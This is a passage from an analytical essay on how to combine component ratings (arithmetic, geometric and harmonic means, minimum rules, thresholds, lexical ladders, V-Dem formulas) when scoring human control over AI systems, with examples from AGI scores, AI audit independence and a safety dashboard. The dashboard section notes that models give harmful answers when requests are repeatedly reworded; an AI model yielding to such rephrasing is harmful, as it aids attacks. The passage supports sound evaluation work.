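| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Minus infinity (lowest rating) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A system that lacks a component entirely can still get a positive score if the exponent is above 0, but it scores zero if the exponent is 0 or below. The last column shows how much stricter than the geometric mean a rule must be before one very poor rating among ten clearly lowers the score.

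The mathematics doesn't determine which exponent is right. One way to choose is to ask the evaluator which system with the same rating on every component would be under as much human control as System C. An evaluator who says 0.6 should use the arithmetic mean, and one who says 0.49 should use the harmonic mean. An evaluator who says 0.3 thinks that only the weakest component matters.

For similar ratings such as 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7, *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) gives arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of 0.867, 0.857 and 0.848. The choice of mean can also make little difference to rankings. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well AI models handle long texts, uses the harmonic mean of three ratings, and switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of its 26 models by more than three places. The scores themselves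 can still change a lot. Ratings of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (*ATLAS* prints 50.6, which doesn't match its own formula). That difference would matter to a regulator with a fixed pass mark, even if the ranking stayed the same.

### GPT-5 and the substitute for zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, used power means to recalculate a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The original score came from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which rates AI models on ten mental abilities and adds up the results, so that 100 per cent means matching a well-educated adult. Both papers rate OpenAI's GPT-5, and its ratings are now out of date, but they are a good example because they are so uneven. The following ratings reproduce Fourati's results:

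| Ability | GPT-5's rating |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 100% |
| Mathematics | 100% |
| General knowledge | 90% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70% |
| Auditory processing | 60% |
| Working memory | 50% |
| Retrieval from long-term memory | 40% |
| Visual processing | 40% |
| Speed | 30% |
| Storage in long-term memory | 0% |

The arithmetic mean of GPT-5's ratings is 58 per cent. (*A Definition of AGI* gives 57, with a lower rating for working memory.) Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent and a harmonic mean of 0. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, so the arithmetic mean exaggerates how close GPT-5 came to it.

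But the geometric mean of these ratings isn't 16 per cent. One of them is zero, so it is exactly 0. Fourati gets 16 per cent by replacing the zero with 0.000001 before multiplying, and the result depends heavily on that choice. With the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the calculation is

(0.009072 × substitute)^(1/10)

where 0.009072 is the product of the other nine ratings. Different substitutes give these results:

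| Substitute for zero | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 39% |
| 0.001 | 31% |
| 0.000001 | 16% |
| 0.000000001 | 8% |
| None | 0% |

Making the number substituted for a zero a thousand times smaller roughly halves a geometric mean of ten components, and cuts a geometric mean of three to a tenth. Depending on the substitute chosen, GPT-5's score could therefore be almost anything up to about 50 per cent, with no change in its abilities.

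Fourati's breakdown of GPT-4's general knowledge is an even clearer case. The model got full marks in four subjects and zero in culture, for an average of 80 per cent. Fourati gives the geometric mean as 6.3 per cent. Since the other four ratings are all 1, this figure is the fifth root of 0.000001, the value used in place of zero, and reflects only that GPT-4 failed one subject out of five. The rule also assumes that culture is necessary for general knowledge, which is doubtful.

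Fourati recommends a different summary, the average of the power means over all exponents from −1 to 1, which is 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4. Its appeal is that it does not rely on a single exponent. Fourati points out that it is closer than the arithmetic mean to the models' results on difficult reasoning tests, such as the 10 to 18 per cent that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. But this average also depends on the substitute for zero. With 0.01 as the substitute, GPT-5 gets about 36 per cent, and the match looks much weaker.

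*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, replaces zeros with 0.000000001 before taking the geometric mean. It gives a zero to the worst organisation on each metric, even if that organisation is only slightly worse than the rest. With three metrics, an organisation that scored 0 on one and 1 on the other two would have a geometric mean of 0.001, compared with 0.22 if zeros were replaced with 0.01.

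The best defence of a substitute for zero, which Fourati mentions, is that it can stand for the smallest ability the test could detect. If an evaluator plants 100 errors and the reviewers catch none, their true detection rate may still be around 1 per cent, so 0.01 is a reasonable substitute. By the same reasoning, a substitute of 0.000001 would need a test with about a million questions. Evaluators who use a substitute should at least publish it and show how the score changes with a larger and a smaller one.

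A power mean with an exponent between 0 and 1 doesn't require replacing zeros with a small positive number, but it gives a positive score to systems that lack a safeguard. System A, for example, scores 0.40 at p = 0.5. Replacing the zero has a similar effect. If an evaluator changes System A's contestability rating from 0 to 0.01, its geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.20, although claimants still have no way to appeal. The zero should stay in the calculation when the evaluator considers the component necessary and it is certain to be absent.

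## The weakest-link rule and must-pass thresholds

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a substitute for zero can use the weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest rating alone:

score = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

System A, the welfare software without an appeals process, scores 0. System B scores 0.6 and System C scores 0.3. The rule needs no weights, and a high rating on one component cannot make up for a low rating on another. Raising System C's oversight rating from 0.9 to 1.0 leaves its score at 0.3, and adding seven easy items to System A leaves its score at 0. The rule suits cases where every component is necessary.

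If the ratings measure harm, the same rule takes the highest rating. Goertz (2022), in *Exercises for Large-N Qualitative Analysis*, quotes a study by Wallace of how states treat prisoners of war. Wallace rates six kinds of abuse, including execution, torture and hazardous labour, as low, medium or high, and uses the worst of the six as the state's overall score. A state that tortures prisoners but feeds them well still gets the rating for torture, because any one of these abuses is a war crime.

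### Changes that the minimum misses

Suppose a hospital's scheduling system rates 0.4 for contestability and 0.9 for both oversight and reversibility. Over two years the hospital cuts the staff who monitor the system and stops practising how to work without it, so the oversight and reversibility ratings both fall to 0.5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Geometric mean | 0.69 | 0.46 |
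| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 |

People have lost much of their control over the system, but the minimum stays at 0.4 until a component falls below that. This is a serious fault for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment. The minimum also gives no credit for improving anything except the weakest component. An organisation that wants a better score will spend its whole budget on that component, even if better monitoring would prevent more harm.

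One remedy is to compare the second-lowest ratings when the lowest are equal, and the third-lowest when those are equal too. Economists call this rule leximin. It ranks the hospital's earlier state above its later one, because 0.9 is higher than 0.5. But it gives a ranking instead of a score, and even the smallest difference in the lowest rating still outweighs any difference in the others. A system with 0.41 on all three components would rank above one with 0.40, 0.9 and 0.9.

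The minimum also tends to fall as evaluators add components. If each component independently has a one in ten chance of rating below 0.3, about 27 per cent of systems with three components and 65 per cent of systems with ten will score below 0.3. As with products, evaluators should compare only systems they have rated on the same components.

### Five rules tested on AI audits

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) compares the minimum with four other rules in a mathematical model of audits of AI agents. The paper grades each audit from 0 to 3 on three kinds of independence: who controls the auditor, how far the auditor's AI tools share components with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three is the audit's overall grade. An audit by someone appointed by a regulator gets a 3 for the first,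 but its overall grade is still 0 if the auditor uses the audited system's own model and relies on that system's reports about itself.

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that anyone who wants an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one kind of independence. A captured auditor will sign anything, an auditor that shares the system's model will tend to overlook the same faults, and altered evidence can support any story. This is a good argument when an opponent is looking for the weakest point, but it assumes that a 2 on one scale is as strong as a 2 on another. They acknowledge that their scales must meet this requirement and that they have not proved they do.

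Three grades with four levels each give 64 possible combinations. For each combination, the model calculates how likely the audit is to find and report each of four kinds of fault. The average of these four probabilities is the expected detection rate. The lowest is the worst-case rate, which an opponent who can choose the fault would face. The rules are the minimum, the mean, the product, a weighted sum with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an all-or-nothing rule that gives 1 to an audit with the top level in all three grades and 0 to any other.

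| Rule | Rank correlation with expected detection | Rank correlation with worst-case detection | Overstates worst case | Understates worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.86 | 0.69 | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product | 0.88 | 0.71 | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.68 | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Weighted sum | 0.73 | – | 90.6% | – |
| All-or-nothing | – | – | 0% | 35.9% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a rule ranks the audits in exactly the same order as the model. By this measure the product does slightly better than the minimum, and for the worst case even the mean is almost as good. The rules differ much more in the level of their scores. With every rule on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean scores 59 of the 64 combinations too high, and its median overstatement is 0.33, compared with zero for the minimum.

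A rule that rarely overstates is not necessarily a good one. The all-or-nothing rule never overstates, but it gives 63 of the 64 combinations the same result. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the minimum because it understates less often than the other cautious rules and because it shows readers how strong the weakest kind of independence is. A product of 4 could come from grades of 1, 2 and 2 or, on a longer scale, from 1, 1 and 4, so readers can learn little from it alone.

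All these figures follow from parameters that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed rather than measured, such as an internal team reporting 60 per cent of the faults it finds. The product's good result is also unsurprising, because the model calculates detection by multiplying together one factor for each kind of independence.

The model treats audits in which the operators review their own work as worthless, an assumption that matters especially for the minimum. If such audits report 20 per cent of the faults they find, the mean's rank correlation with the worst case stays at 0.68, while the minimum's drops to 0.58. The minimum therefore does well only if a zero really makes an audit worthless. The finding that averages overstate the worst case is more robust. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied how strongly failures coincide for different faults, the mean still overstated the worst case 92 per cent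 of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the minimum and 29 per cent for the product.

Audits with the same lowest grade can also differ greatly. Among those with an overall grade of 1, the worst-case detection rate ranges from 0 to 51.6 per cent, so Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to publish all three grades.

### The worst case within a component

An evaluator can also take the lowest rating within a component and then average the results. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) does this for the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI prioritises: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its dashboard scores how safely AI models behave rather than how well people control them, but it involves the same choice of rule.

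The dashboard covers 18 models and 1,188 test items. Each item, such as a harmful request, appears in several rewordings and in a simulated workplace scenario. The average view counts every response, while the worst-case view takes the lowest score for each item and averages those scores. If a model scores 90, 90 and 30 on three versions of one item, and 80 on every version of another, its average is 75 but its worst-case score is (30 + 80) / 2 = 55.

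Every model scores 14 to 37 points lower in the worst-case view. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 50 and 36. Llama's answers evidently depend more on the request's phrasing. The minimum makes sense here because a person who wants help with an attack can keep rephrasing the request and needs only one answer.

Averaging across items still lets high scores compensate for low ones. A model that fails completely on one item in ten and behaves perfectly on the rest gets 90 in either view. The overall score also averages the four risks. In one view of the dashboard, xAI's models score 59.6 overall and Z.ai's score 59.3. Both companies do worst on manipulation, with 41.4 for xAI and 48.1 for Z.ai, so taking the minimum across the four risks would reverse their order.

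Worst-case scores also depend on how many versions each item has. If each version independently has a 5 per cent chance of drawing a bad response, the chance of at least one bad response from five versions is 23 per cent. Rewording an item can also change what it tests. When Emmerson and colleagues had a person check a sample of rewritten items, 83 per cent kept the original harm, so some of the lowest scores may come from items that no longer test the same thing.

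For human oversight, the choice between an average and a minimum depends on whether someone can choose when errors happen. The bank with nobody on its night shift catches 60 per cent of errors that are spread evenly, but none of those caused by fraudsters who wait for the night. To rate its oversight against such fraudsters, the bank should use the lowest score among its shifts, though it can still average repeated tests of the same shift.

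### Minimum standards beside a total

A must-pass threshold is a minimum rating that a component has to reach, whatever the total score. If every component has the same threshold, this is equivalent to requiring the lowest rating to reach that threshold. But an evaluator can set different thresholds for different components, or set them only for necessary components. The demolition robot always scores 0 under the weakest-link rule because nobody can undo its work, but it can pass if the threshold is 0.8 for oversight and there is none for reversibility.

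Freedom House lists a country as an electoral democracy only if it scores at least 7 of the 12 points for Electoral Process, 20 of the 40 for political rights as a whole and 30 of the 60 for civil liberties. It added the civil liberties requirement with the 2018 edition, reasoning that democratic elections need some respect for the rule of law and for liberties such as freedom of assembly, as well as fair balloting and political competition.

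The imaginary country that scored 88 without holding elections counts as Free but fails this test, because it has 0 points for Electoral Process. A country can also pass the test without being Free. According to Democracy Without Borders, 106 of the 195 countries in the 2026 edition are electoral democracies. Only 89 countries and territories are Free, so at least 17 of the electoral democracies are not.

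The thresholds apply to sums, however, so high ratings can still compensate for low ones within the same sum. A country could get 0 for the election of its head of government, 4 for its legislative elections and 3 for its electoral laws, and still reach the required 7 for Electoral Process. Freedom House would have to set a threshold for each question to prevent this.

Thresholds also don't show how badly a case fails. Goertz discusses a measure of human security by King and Murray, who count people as poor in a broad sense if they fall below the threshold in any one area of life. Someone who is tortured counts the same as someone who is tortured and starving. King and Murray regard this as an advantage, because they don't have to decide how much worse the second condition is. But an evaluator who reports only "fail" gives a regulator no help in deciding which of two failing systems to deal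 with first. King and Murray also say they need no weights, but Goertz replies that treating each area as necessary is itself a way of weighting it.

A fixed threshold can also reject the better of two cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally require audits of high-risk systems to have a grade of at least 2 on each kind of independence. An audit with grades of 1, 3 and 3 fails, while one with 2, 2 and 2 just passes, even though the worst-case detection rate in their model is 51.6 per cent for the first and 45.8 per cent for the second. They conclude that their thresholds are placeholders until someone measures how much each grade is worth.

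The separate checks that Nayak and colleagues recommend for autonomous cyber weapons have the same problem. A system with 0.84 on Audit and perfect ratings elsewhere has a total of 0.984, far above the threshold of 0.875, but it fails because its Audit rating is below the borderline system's 0.85. This result is hard to defend unless something important changes between 0.84 and 0.85.

Researchers who use V-Dem's data also combine a total with thresholds. Their classification counts a country as a democracy only if it scores above 0.5 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy and meets minimum ratings for multiparty competition and for free and fair elections. They deliberately made no other component necessary, so that strengths in one area could offset weaknesses in another. Goertz asks whether the extra conditions amount to a criticism of the index, since an index that worked properly wouldn't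 need them.

In practice the extra conditions rarely change the result. Kasuya and Mori (2021) found in *Re-examining thresholds of continuous democracy measures* that the 0.5 line alone gives the same result as the full rule for 18,626 of 18,649 country-years (one country in one year). A country with a high total almost always has competitive elections too. If the components of AI control are less closely related, as seems likely, must-pass thresholds would change the result for many more systems.

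### Conditions in a fixed order

Some necessary conditions matter only once others are in place. Skaaning, Gerring and Bartusevičius (2015), in *A Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy*, use this idea to build a scale in which every level adds a condition:

| Level | What the country has |
|---|---|
| 0 | No national elections |
| 1 | Elections, but with only one party or none |
| 2 | Multiparty elections for the legislature |
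| 3 | Multiparty elections for the legislature and the chief executive |
| 4 | Elections that the opposition could win |
| 5 | The same, with the vote for all men or all women |
| 6 | The same, with the vote for all men and all women |

On the Lexical Index, a country's score is the highest level it reaches without missing a condition. Once it misses one, the later conditions don't count. A one-party state that lets all adults vote for its legislature and chief executive meets four of the six yes-or-no conditions, because both offices are elective and both men and women can vote. Nineteenth-century Britain also meets four, because it had competitive multiparty elections for both offices, although only about 9 per cent of adults could vote after the reform of 1832. A simple count would give both countries 4, but the Lexical Index gives the one-party state 1 and Britain 4.

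Taking the minimum of the same six conditions would give 0 to both countries and to every other country below level 6. The Lexical Index also requires every condition for a full score, but it records progress towards that score. Its scores are easy to interpret because each level stands for one kind of regime, whereas many combinations of ratings can produce a Polity score of −6.

A country's score depends on the order of the conditions. Skaaning and colleagues allow two reasons for putting one condition before another: it is more central to the concept, or the later condition depends on it. Some of their steps follow from logic, since a country can't have multiparty elections without elections. Putting competition before suffrage doesn't, so they argue that voting gives people power only if it can remove their leaders, and that until then the right to vote is meaningless or even a tool of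 the elite. They write that North Korea would hardly be less democratic if it took the vote away from some of its citizens. Someone who considers political equality the core of democracy might still object to ranking a country where 9 per cent of adults vote so far above one where everybody does.

Even this index allows some substitution. Full suffrage for either sex is enough for level 5, and elections for either the legislature or the executive are enough for level 1. The index relies mostly on legal facts, which makes it easy to check but can lead it to rate a country too highly. The coders ignore informal barriers to voting, such as those that kept Black citizens in the American South from the polls before 1965. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake by giving credit for a written right of appeal that nobody could use.

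A higher level is also not better in every respect. When Skaaning and colleagues compared the levels with data on state repression, countries at levels 1 and 2 were significantly less repressive than countries without elections, but countries at level 3 were not. They suggest that an opposition that can organise but cannot win provokes more conflict with the government. The numbers show only the order of the levels, so averaging them with other ratings would be risky.

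### A draft ladder for AI control

A similar scale for AI control might have five steps. Its order is defensible only if each step is of little use without the ones before it:

| Step | Condition | Does it depend on the step before? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff can see what the system does, live or in a record | First step |
| 2 | Staff notice most errors in time to act | Yes, they can't notice what they can't see |
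| 3 | Staff can stop the system | Yes, otherwise they would stop it at the right time only by luck |
| 4 | Staff can undo its actions | No, undoing can replace stopping |
| 5 | Affected people can get wrong decisions changed | Only partly |

The first three steps are in a sensible order, but the fourth is not, because stopping is enough for the demolition robot and undoing is enough for the email sorter. The solution is to use a single step that requires either ability, as Skaaning and colleagues do for level 5. For some systems only one of the two abilities is adequate, so the evaluator has to decide which one counts.

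Contestability is harder to place on the ladder. It depends on records and on someone having the power to change a decision, but it doesn't require staff to notice errors. Suppose a benefits office keeps good records and runs an excellent appeals process, but has stopped monitoring its software. It scores 1 on the ladder, the same as an office with good records and no appeals, even though appeals matter more to claimants when nobody else is looking for errors. The argument for not counting suffrage until earlier conditions are met is that a vote changes nothing in a one-party state. That argument doesn't apply here, because appeals in this office do change decisions.

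System A's score also depends on the order of the conditions. It lacks only the last one, contestability, so it reaches step 4 of 5. If contestability came first, it would score 0. An official might find the first order natural and a claimant the second, and examining the software would not settle which of them is right.

Two shorter ladders avoid this problem. On the oversight ladder, staff can first see what the system does, then also notice most errors, and then also stop or undo its actions. On the appeals ladder, affected people first learn about a decision, then can also challenge it, and then can usually get it changed if it is wrong. The order of the appeals ladder is also sound, because people must know about a decision before they can challenge it and must be able to challenge it before they can win.

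| | Oversight ladder (of 3) | Appeals ladder (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 3 | 1 |
| System B | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| System C | 3 | 2 |

This assumes that claimants in System A at least learn when a payment stops, and that System B's slow appeals process usually corrects the decisions people challenge. System B's place on the oversight ladder is uncertain because its officials catch only some errors, and the second step requires them to catch most. If they catch 60 per cent, System B passes the second step if "most" means more than half, but stays on the first if it means more than 80 per cent. If it passes the second, it could reach the third, because its officials can also repair some of the damage.

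### Where to draw the line

Every threshold and yes-or-no step needs a cut-off, and people often choose round numbers without giving a reason. Kasuya and Mori looked for the reasoning behind the cut-offs that researchers use to separate democracies from other countries in three well-known indices, and found almost none. The researchers who proposed a cut-off of 0.5 for V-Dem's index call it "admittedly arbitrary".

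Kasuya and Mori therefore worked backwards from three datasets that classify countries as democracies or not by written conditions, such as an elected government and legislature. For each index they tried every possible cut-off and kept the one that agreed best with these classifications on average:

| Index | Usual cut-off | Best-matching cut-off | Agreement, usual and best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House (1 to 7, lower is freer) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 86.3% and 91.0% |
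| Polity (−10 to +10) | 6 | 5 | 91.8% and 92.8% |
| V-Dem's electoral index (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.39 | 89.8% and 91.6% |

The usual cut-offs are all stricter than the written conditions. Agreement improves only a little because most countries are far from the line between classes, but 1,928 country-years in 140 countries still change class. This could affect a study that counts declining democracies, since these are often near that line.

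A cut-off has a clear meaning only once someone has said which conditions it stands for, so this result doesn't make 0.39 the correct one. When Kasuya and Mori required votes for women as well in one of the datasets, the best match for V-Dem's index rose from 0.39 to 0.48. They also matched V-Dem's index to a later version of the Lexical Index, which has a seventh level for countries that respect political liberties. The best cut-off was 0.43 for level 6, which requires competitive elections with universal suffrage, and 0.66 for level 7. The usual 0.5 is therefore stricter than the level 6 standard and looser than the level 7 standard.

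Evaluators of AI systems could use the same method. Suppose they have rated 40 systems for contestability, and testers then file appeals against decisions they know to be wrong. If nearly all the systems rated 0.45 or higher correct those decisions, and few of the others do, 0.45 is a better threshold than a round number like 0.5. But Kasuya and Mori's method treats passing a system whose appeals don't work as no worse than failing one whose appeals do. The first mistake may do far more harm, in which case the threshold should be higher than the one that best matches the test results.

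A must-pass threshold also works better when few cases fall near it. Skaaning and colleagues could require votes for all men at level 5 because countries with competitive elections usually gave the vote either to between 20 and 60 per cent of men or to nearly all of them, so lowering the threshold from 100 to 90 per cent would change few scores. It may be similarly clear whether an AI system has a working stop button, but the share of errors that staff notice can take any value, and many systems may fall close to whatever threshold the evaluator chooses.

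For those systems, reporting a third result is more honest than forcing a pass or fail. V-Dem's researchers estimated that 12 per cent of countries in 2016 were in a grey zone between democracy and autocracy, and Goertz asks whether such cases should have their own category, "cannot tell". An AI evaluator can usually gather more evidence in such a case. For example, if reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors and the threshold is 80 per cent, the evaluator can plant 200 more before deciding.

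## Rules that mix an average with a penalty for weakness

An average can hide a missing safeguard, while a product or a minimum gives zero both to an excellent system with one gap and to a system with no safeguards. Some index builders therefore combine an average with the result of a stricter rule, so that a missing component lowers the score a lot but not to zero. The best-known example is an index of democracy, and a newer one rates companies that run AI agents.

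### V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index

V-Dem's main index follows the political scientist Robert Dahl's account of what electoral democracy requires. It has five components, each rated from 0 to 1: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression (including access to independent sources of information) and suffrage. In *V-Dem Methodology v16*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) combine them in two steps:

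average = ⅛ officials + ¼ elections + ¼ association + ¼ expression + ⅛ suffrage

score = ½ × average + ½ × product of all five

Elected officials and suffrage count half as much as the other components in the average because a country can score well on them by meeting formal criteria. Teorell, Coppedge and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Electoral Democracy with V-Dem Data*, call these two components "façade-like". They have in mind mostly communist and post-communist states that let every adult vote for the country's leaders but manipulated the elections and repressed free expression. A state that rates 1 on the two formal components and 0 on the other three scores 0.125, while the product that Munck and Verkuilen prefer would give it 0.

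The index has two halves, a product and an average, because Coppedge and colleagues accept both ways of structuring the concept, necessary conditions and family resemblance. They justify the product for much the same reason as Munck and Verkuilen, that the right to vote hardly matters when the opposition can't run or officials falsify the count. They support the average with the example of Switzerland before 1971, when women could not vote in national elections but could still join associations, strike, protest and read independent newspapers. Their situation was less undemocratic than that of people without the vote in Italy under Mussolini. Liechtenstein before 2003 is a similar case, because its people did not elect the executive but were free to organise and express themselves.

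The Swiss example supports the average less than it seems to, because the product alone can also distinguish Switzerland from Italy. Suppose suffrage is 0.5 in both countries, and the other four components are all 1 in Switzerland and 0.1 in Italy. The product is then 0.5 for Switzerland and almost zero for Italy. An average would be needed to tell them apart only if suffrage were 0 in both countries.

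Teorell and colleagues give a better reason for combining an average with a product. Authoritarian governments sometimes lift censorship and legalise parties before they hold a first free election. The product stays at zero until then, but if the ratings for association and expression both rise from 0 to 0.6, the average rises by 0.3 and the index by 0.15. Teorell and colleagues agree that the minimum is the strictest reading of a necessary condition, but they don't use it as the stricter half of the index because one component would determine the whole result, while a product retains information from all five.

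Neither argument determines how much each half should count. Coppedge and colleagues weight the halves equally because they have "no strong reason to prefer" one to the other.

### How much one failure costs

Suppose a country is perfect except that its elections are a sham and rate 0. The product is 0 and the average is 0.75, so the country scores 0.375. No country can reach the usual mark of 0.5 with a zero on any component:

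| Component rated low, with all others at 1 | Score if it is 0 | Lowest rating that reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean elections, association or expression | 0.375 | 0.20 |
| Elected officials or suffrage | 0.44 | 0.11 |

How well the penalty guards against a serious weakness depends on the cut-off for passing. The cut-off that best matched other classifications in Kasuya and Mori's test was 0.39, so a country where nobody could vote might still pass with a score of 0.44.

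Even with a cutoff of 0.5, a country can pass with a rating only a little above zero. If clean elections rate 0.3 and everything else is perfect, the product is 0.3, the average is 0.825 and the country passes with 0.56. Such cases are a good reason for the separate minimum ratings that V-Dem's researchers add when they classify regimes. A country that rates 0.75 on everything fails with 0.49, because five ratings of 0.75 multiply to only 0.24. It is hard to see why this country should count as less of an electoral democracy than one with perfect liberties and badly flawed elections.

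The product also makes the same change in ratings affect the score more near the top of the scale. If all five ratings rise from 0.1 to 0.3, the score rises by 0.10. If they rise from 0.8 to 1.0, it rises by 0.44. If a strong democracy and an autocracy decline by the same amount on every component, the democracy therefore loses far more points.

Teorell and colleagues see an advantage in using both halves, because the average mostly separates undemocratic countries from one another and the product mostly separates democratic ones, so the mix covers the whole range. In their data, the average could be as high as 0.77 when the product was zero. The component at zero must have been elected officials or suffrage, since a zero on any of the other three limits the average to 0.75. The mix gives such a country about 0.39, which is low but well above the score of a country with no elections and no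 freedoms.

### Elections as a condition for other kinds of democracy

V-Dem has four more indices, for liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian democracy. Each combines the electoral index, P, with a rating H for whatever distinguishes that kind of democracy. For liberal democracy, H covers individual rights and limits on the executive. The formula is

score = ¼ P^1.585 + ¼ H + ½ P^1.585 × H

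The added terms and the product again have equal weight. The exponent comes from an anchor point, a case whose score Coppedge and colleagues fixed in advance. They decided that a country exactly at the 0.5 mark for electoral democracy, with a perfect H, should score 0.5. If q stands for 0.5 raised to the unknown exponent, then

¼ q + ¼ + ½ q = ½

¾ q = ¼

q = ⅓

The exponent has to turn 0.5 into ⅓, so it is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.585. Without it, the same country would score 0.625.

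In this formula, H counts for more as elections improve. Raising H from 0 to 1 adds 0.25 to the score when P is 0, 0.42 when P is 0.5 and 0.75 when P is 1. Coppedge and colleagues follow a widespread view that a country has to reach a basic standard of electoral democracy before its other qualities can contribute much.

A country with P at 0 and H at 1 still gets 0.25. Goertz objects to V-Dem adding terms in its formula because this allows such results. Coppedge and colleagues defend them, arguing that deliberation, for example, still matters without electoral democracy.

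An average inside H weakens the penalty further. For liberal democracy, H is the plain average of three elements that V-Dem treats as substitutes: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. If a government took complete control of the courts in a country with perfect scores, and nothing else changed, H would fall to 0.67 and the liberal democracy score to 0.75. The product can't fully penalise the loss of the courts because it uses only the average of the three elements.

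### Why similar rankings don't settle the choice

Coppedge and colleagues compared the Electoral Democracy Index with five alternatives: the product alone, the average alone, a mix that gives the product twice the weight of the average, a mix that does the reverse, and a version that gives suffrage six times the weight of the other components in the average. The official scores correlate with these alternatives at 0.94 to 0.99, which they attribute to strong correlations among most of the components.

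The correlations are less helpful for a fixed pass mark, because the formulas differ mainly in their mean values, and the more multiplicative formulas have means closer to zero. The country that scores 0.75 on everything passes the 0.5 mark under the average but fails under both the official index and the product.

Two rules can also have a high correlation and still rank a few uneven cases very differently. In a set of 100 imaginary AI systems, 99 each have the same rating on all three components of control, with ratings spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the systems, and the other is System A. The average and the minimum have a correlation of 0.98, but System A comes 41st by the average and ties for last by the minimum. If 20 of the 100 systems were like System A, the correlation would fall to 0.69, so it mostly reflects how rare uneven cases are.

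V-Dem's five components are less uniform than the high correlations suggest. Teorell and colleagues calculated how closely they moved together in 3,231 election years. The correlation was 0.92 between freedom of association and freedom of expression, but only 0.15 between suffrage and freedom of association and 0.16 between elected officials and clean elections. Contrary to the later methodology, Teorell and colleagues concluded that the choice of rule matters more because the components vary somewhat independently. The two positions are compatible because clean elections, association and expression move closely together and make up three quarters of the average. This keeps the formulas' scores similar overall, though suffrage and elected officials can make them produce different scores for particular countries.

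The formula can also change research findings. *Should We Care More About Data Aggregation* found this for democracy indices and predicts similar effects for other social science indices.

### Whether the components of AI control move together

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) divides the control of a company's AI agents into four layers. The first covers each agent, for example through limits on its spending and access to tools. The second covers groups of agents that share memory or pass work to one another, where one agent's error can spread. The third covers the people who supervise the agents. The fourth covers the operation of all the agents together, including how the company releases, monitors and rolls back changes.

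Oversight capacity belongs mainly to the third layer, though people also depend on monitoring in the other layers. The third and fourth layers include ways to undo an agent's actions. Telukunta and colleagues list no mechanism that lets affected people challenge a decision, so their framework omits contestability.

They checked the public documentation of 22 tools for managing agents and recorded which layers each tool fully covers:

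| Type of tool | Individual agents | Groups of agents | Human supervision | Whole operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and gateways (6 tools) | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitoring and evaluation (9 tools) | 11% | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Software for coordinating agents (7 tools) | 86% | 0% | 100% | 14% |

A company that buys a guardrail and a monitoring platform may therefore have good controls on individual agents and an excellent view of its whole operation, but little support for the people who are supposed to intervene. No tool fully covers groups of agents. These figures describe what vendors sell, and a company can build the missing parts itself, but they fit the earlier suspicion that some AI safeguards can be present without others.

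Telukunta and colleagues also scored 35 companies' deployments of AI agents, using case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements. For each layer, a deployment gets 0 if there is no evidence of any mechanism, 0.25 if at least a quarter of the listed mechanisms are in use on some agents, and higher ratings for broader and better-tested use. All 35 got 0 on the layer for groups of agents, and 28 of them got 0.25 on three other layers.

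Three of the layers do seem to move together here, but this is probably due in part to the method, since the ratings are coarse and a mechanism that a company hasn't described in public counts as absent. The zero also needs caution, because the sample consists of systems with several agents or with agents that use tools, so it may include some that have a single agent and no group to monitor. For those systems, the missing layer isn't a failure of control, just as the missing undo button isn't one for the demolition robot. Still, if the ratings are even roughly right, AI systems are normally uneven, and the choice of rule affects nearly every score.

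### The CASE index

To turn the four layers into one score, Telukunta and colleagues use

score = 0.6 × lowest rating + 0.4 × average

This score equals the average minus 60 per cent of the gap between the average and the lowest rating. Companies reach the four levels at scores of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00.

In the worked example, a company rates 0.75 for individual agents, 0.25 for groups, 0.50 for supervision and 0.75 for its whole operation. Its average is 0.56, but its index score is 0.375, which puts it at the first level. Raising the rating for individual agents to 1.00 would increase the score to 0.40, while raising the rating for groups to 0.50 would increase it to 0.55 and move the company to the second level. Both changes would raise the average by the same amount, so only the index gives the company more reason to spend money on its weakest layer.

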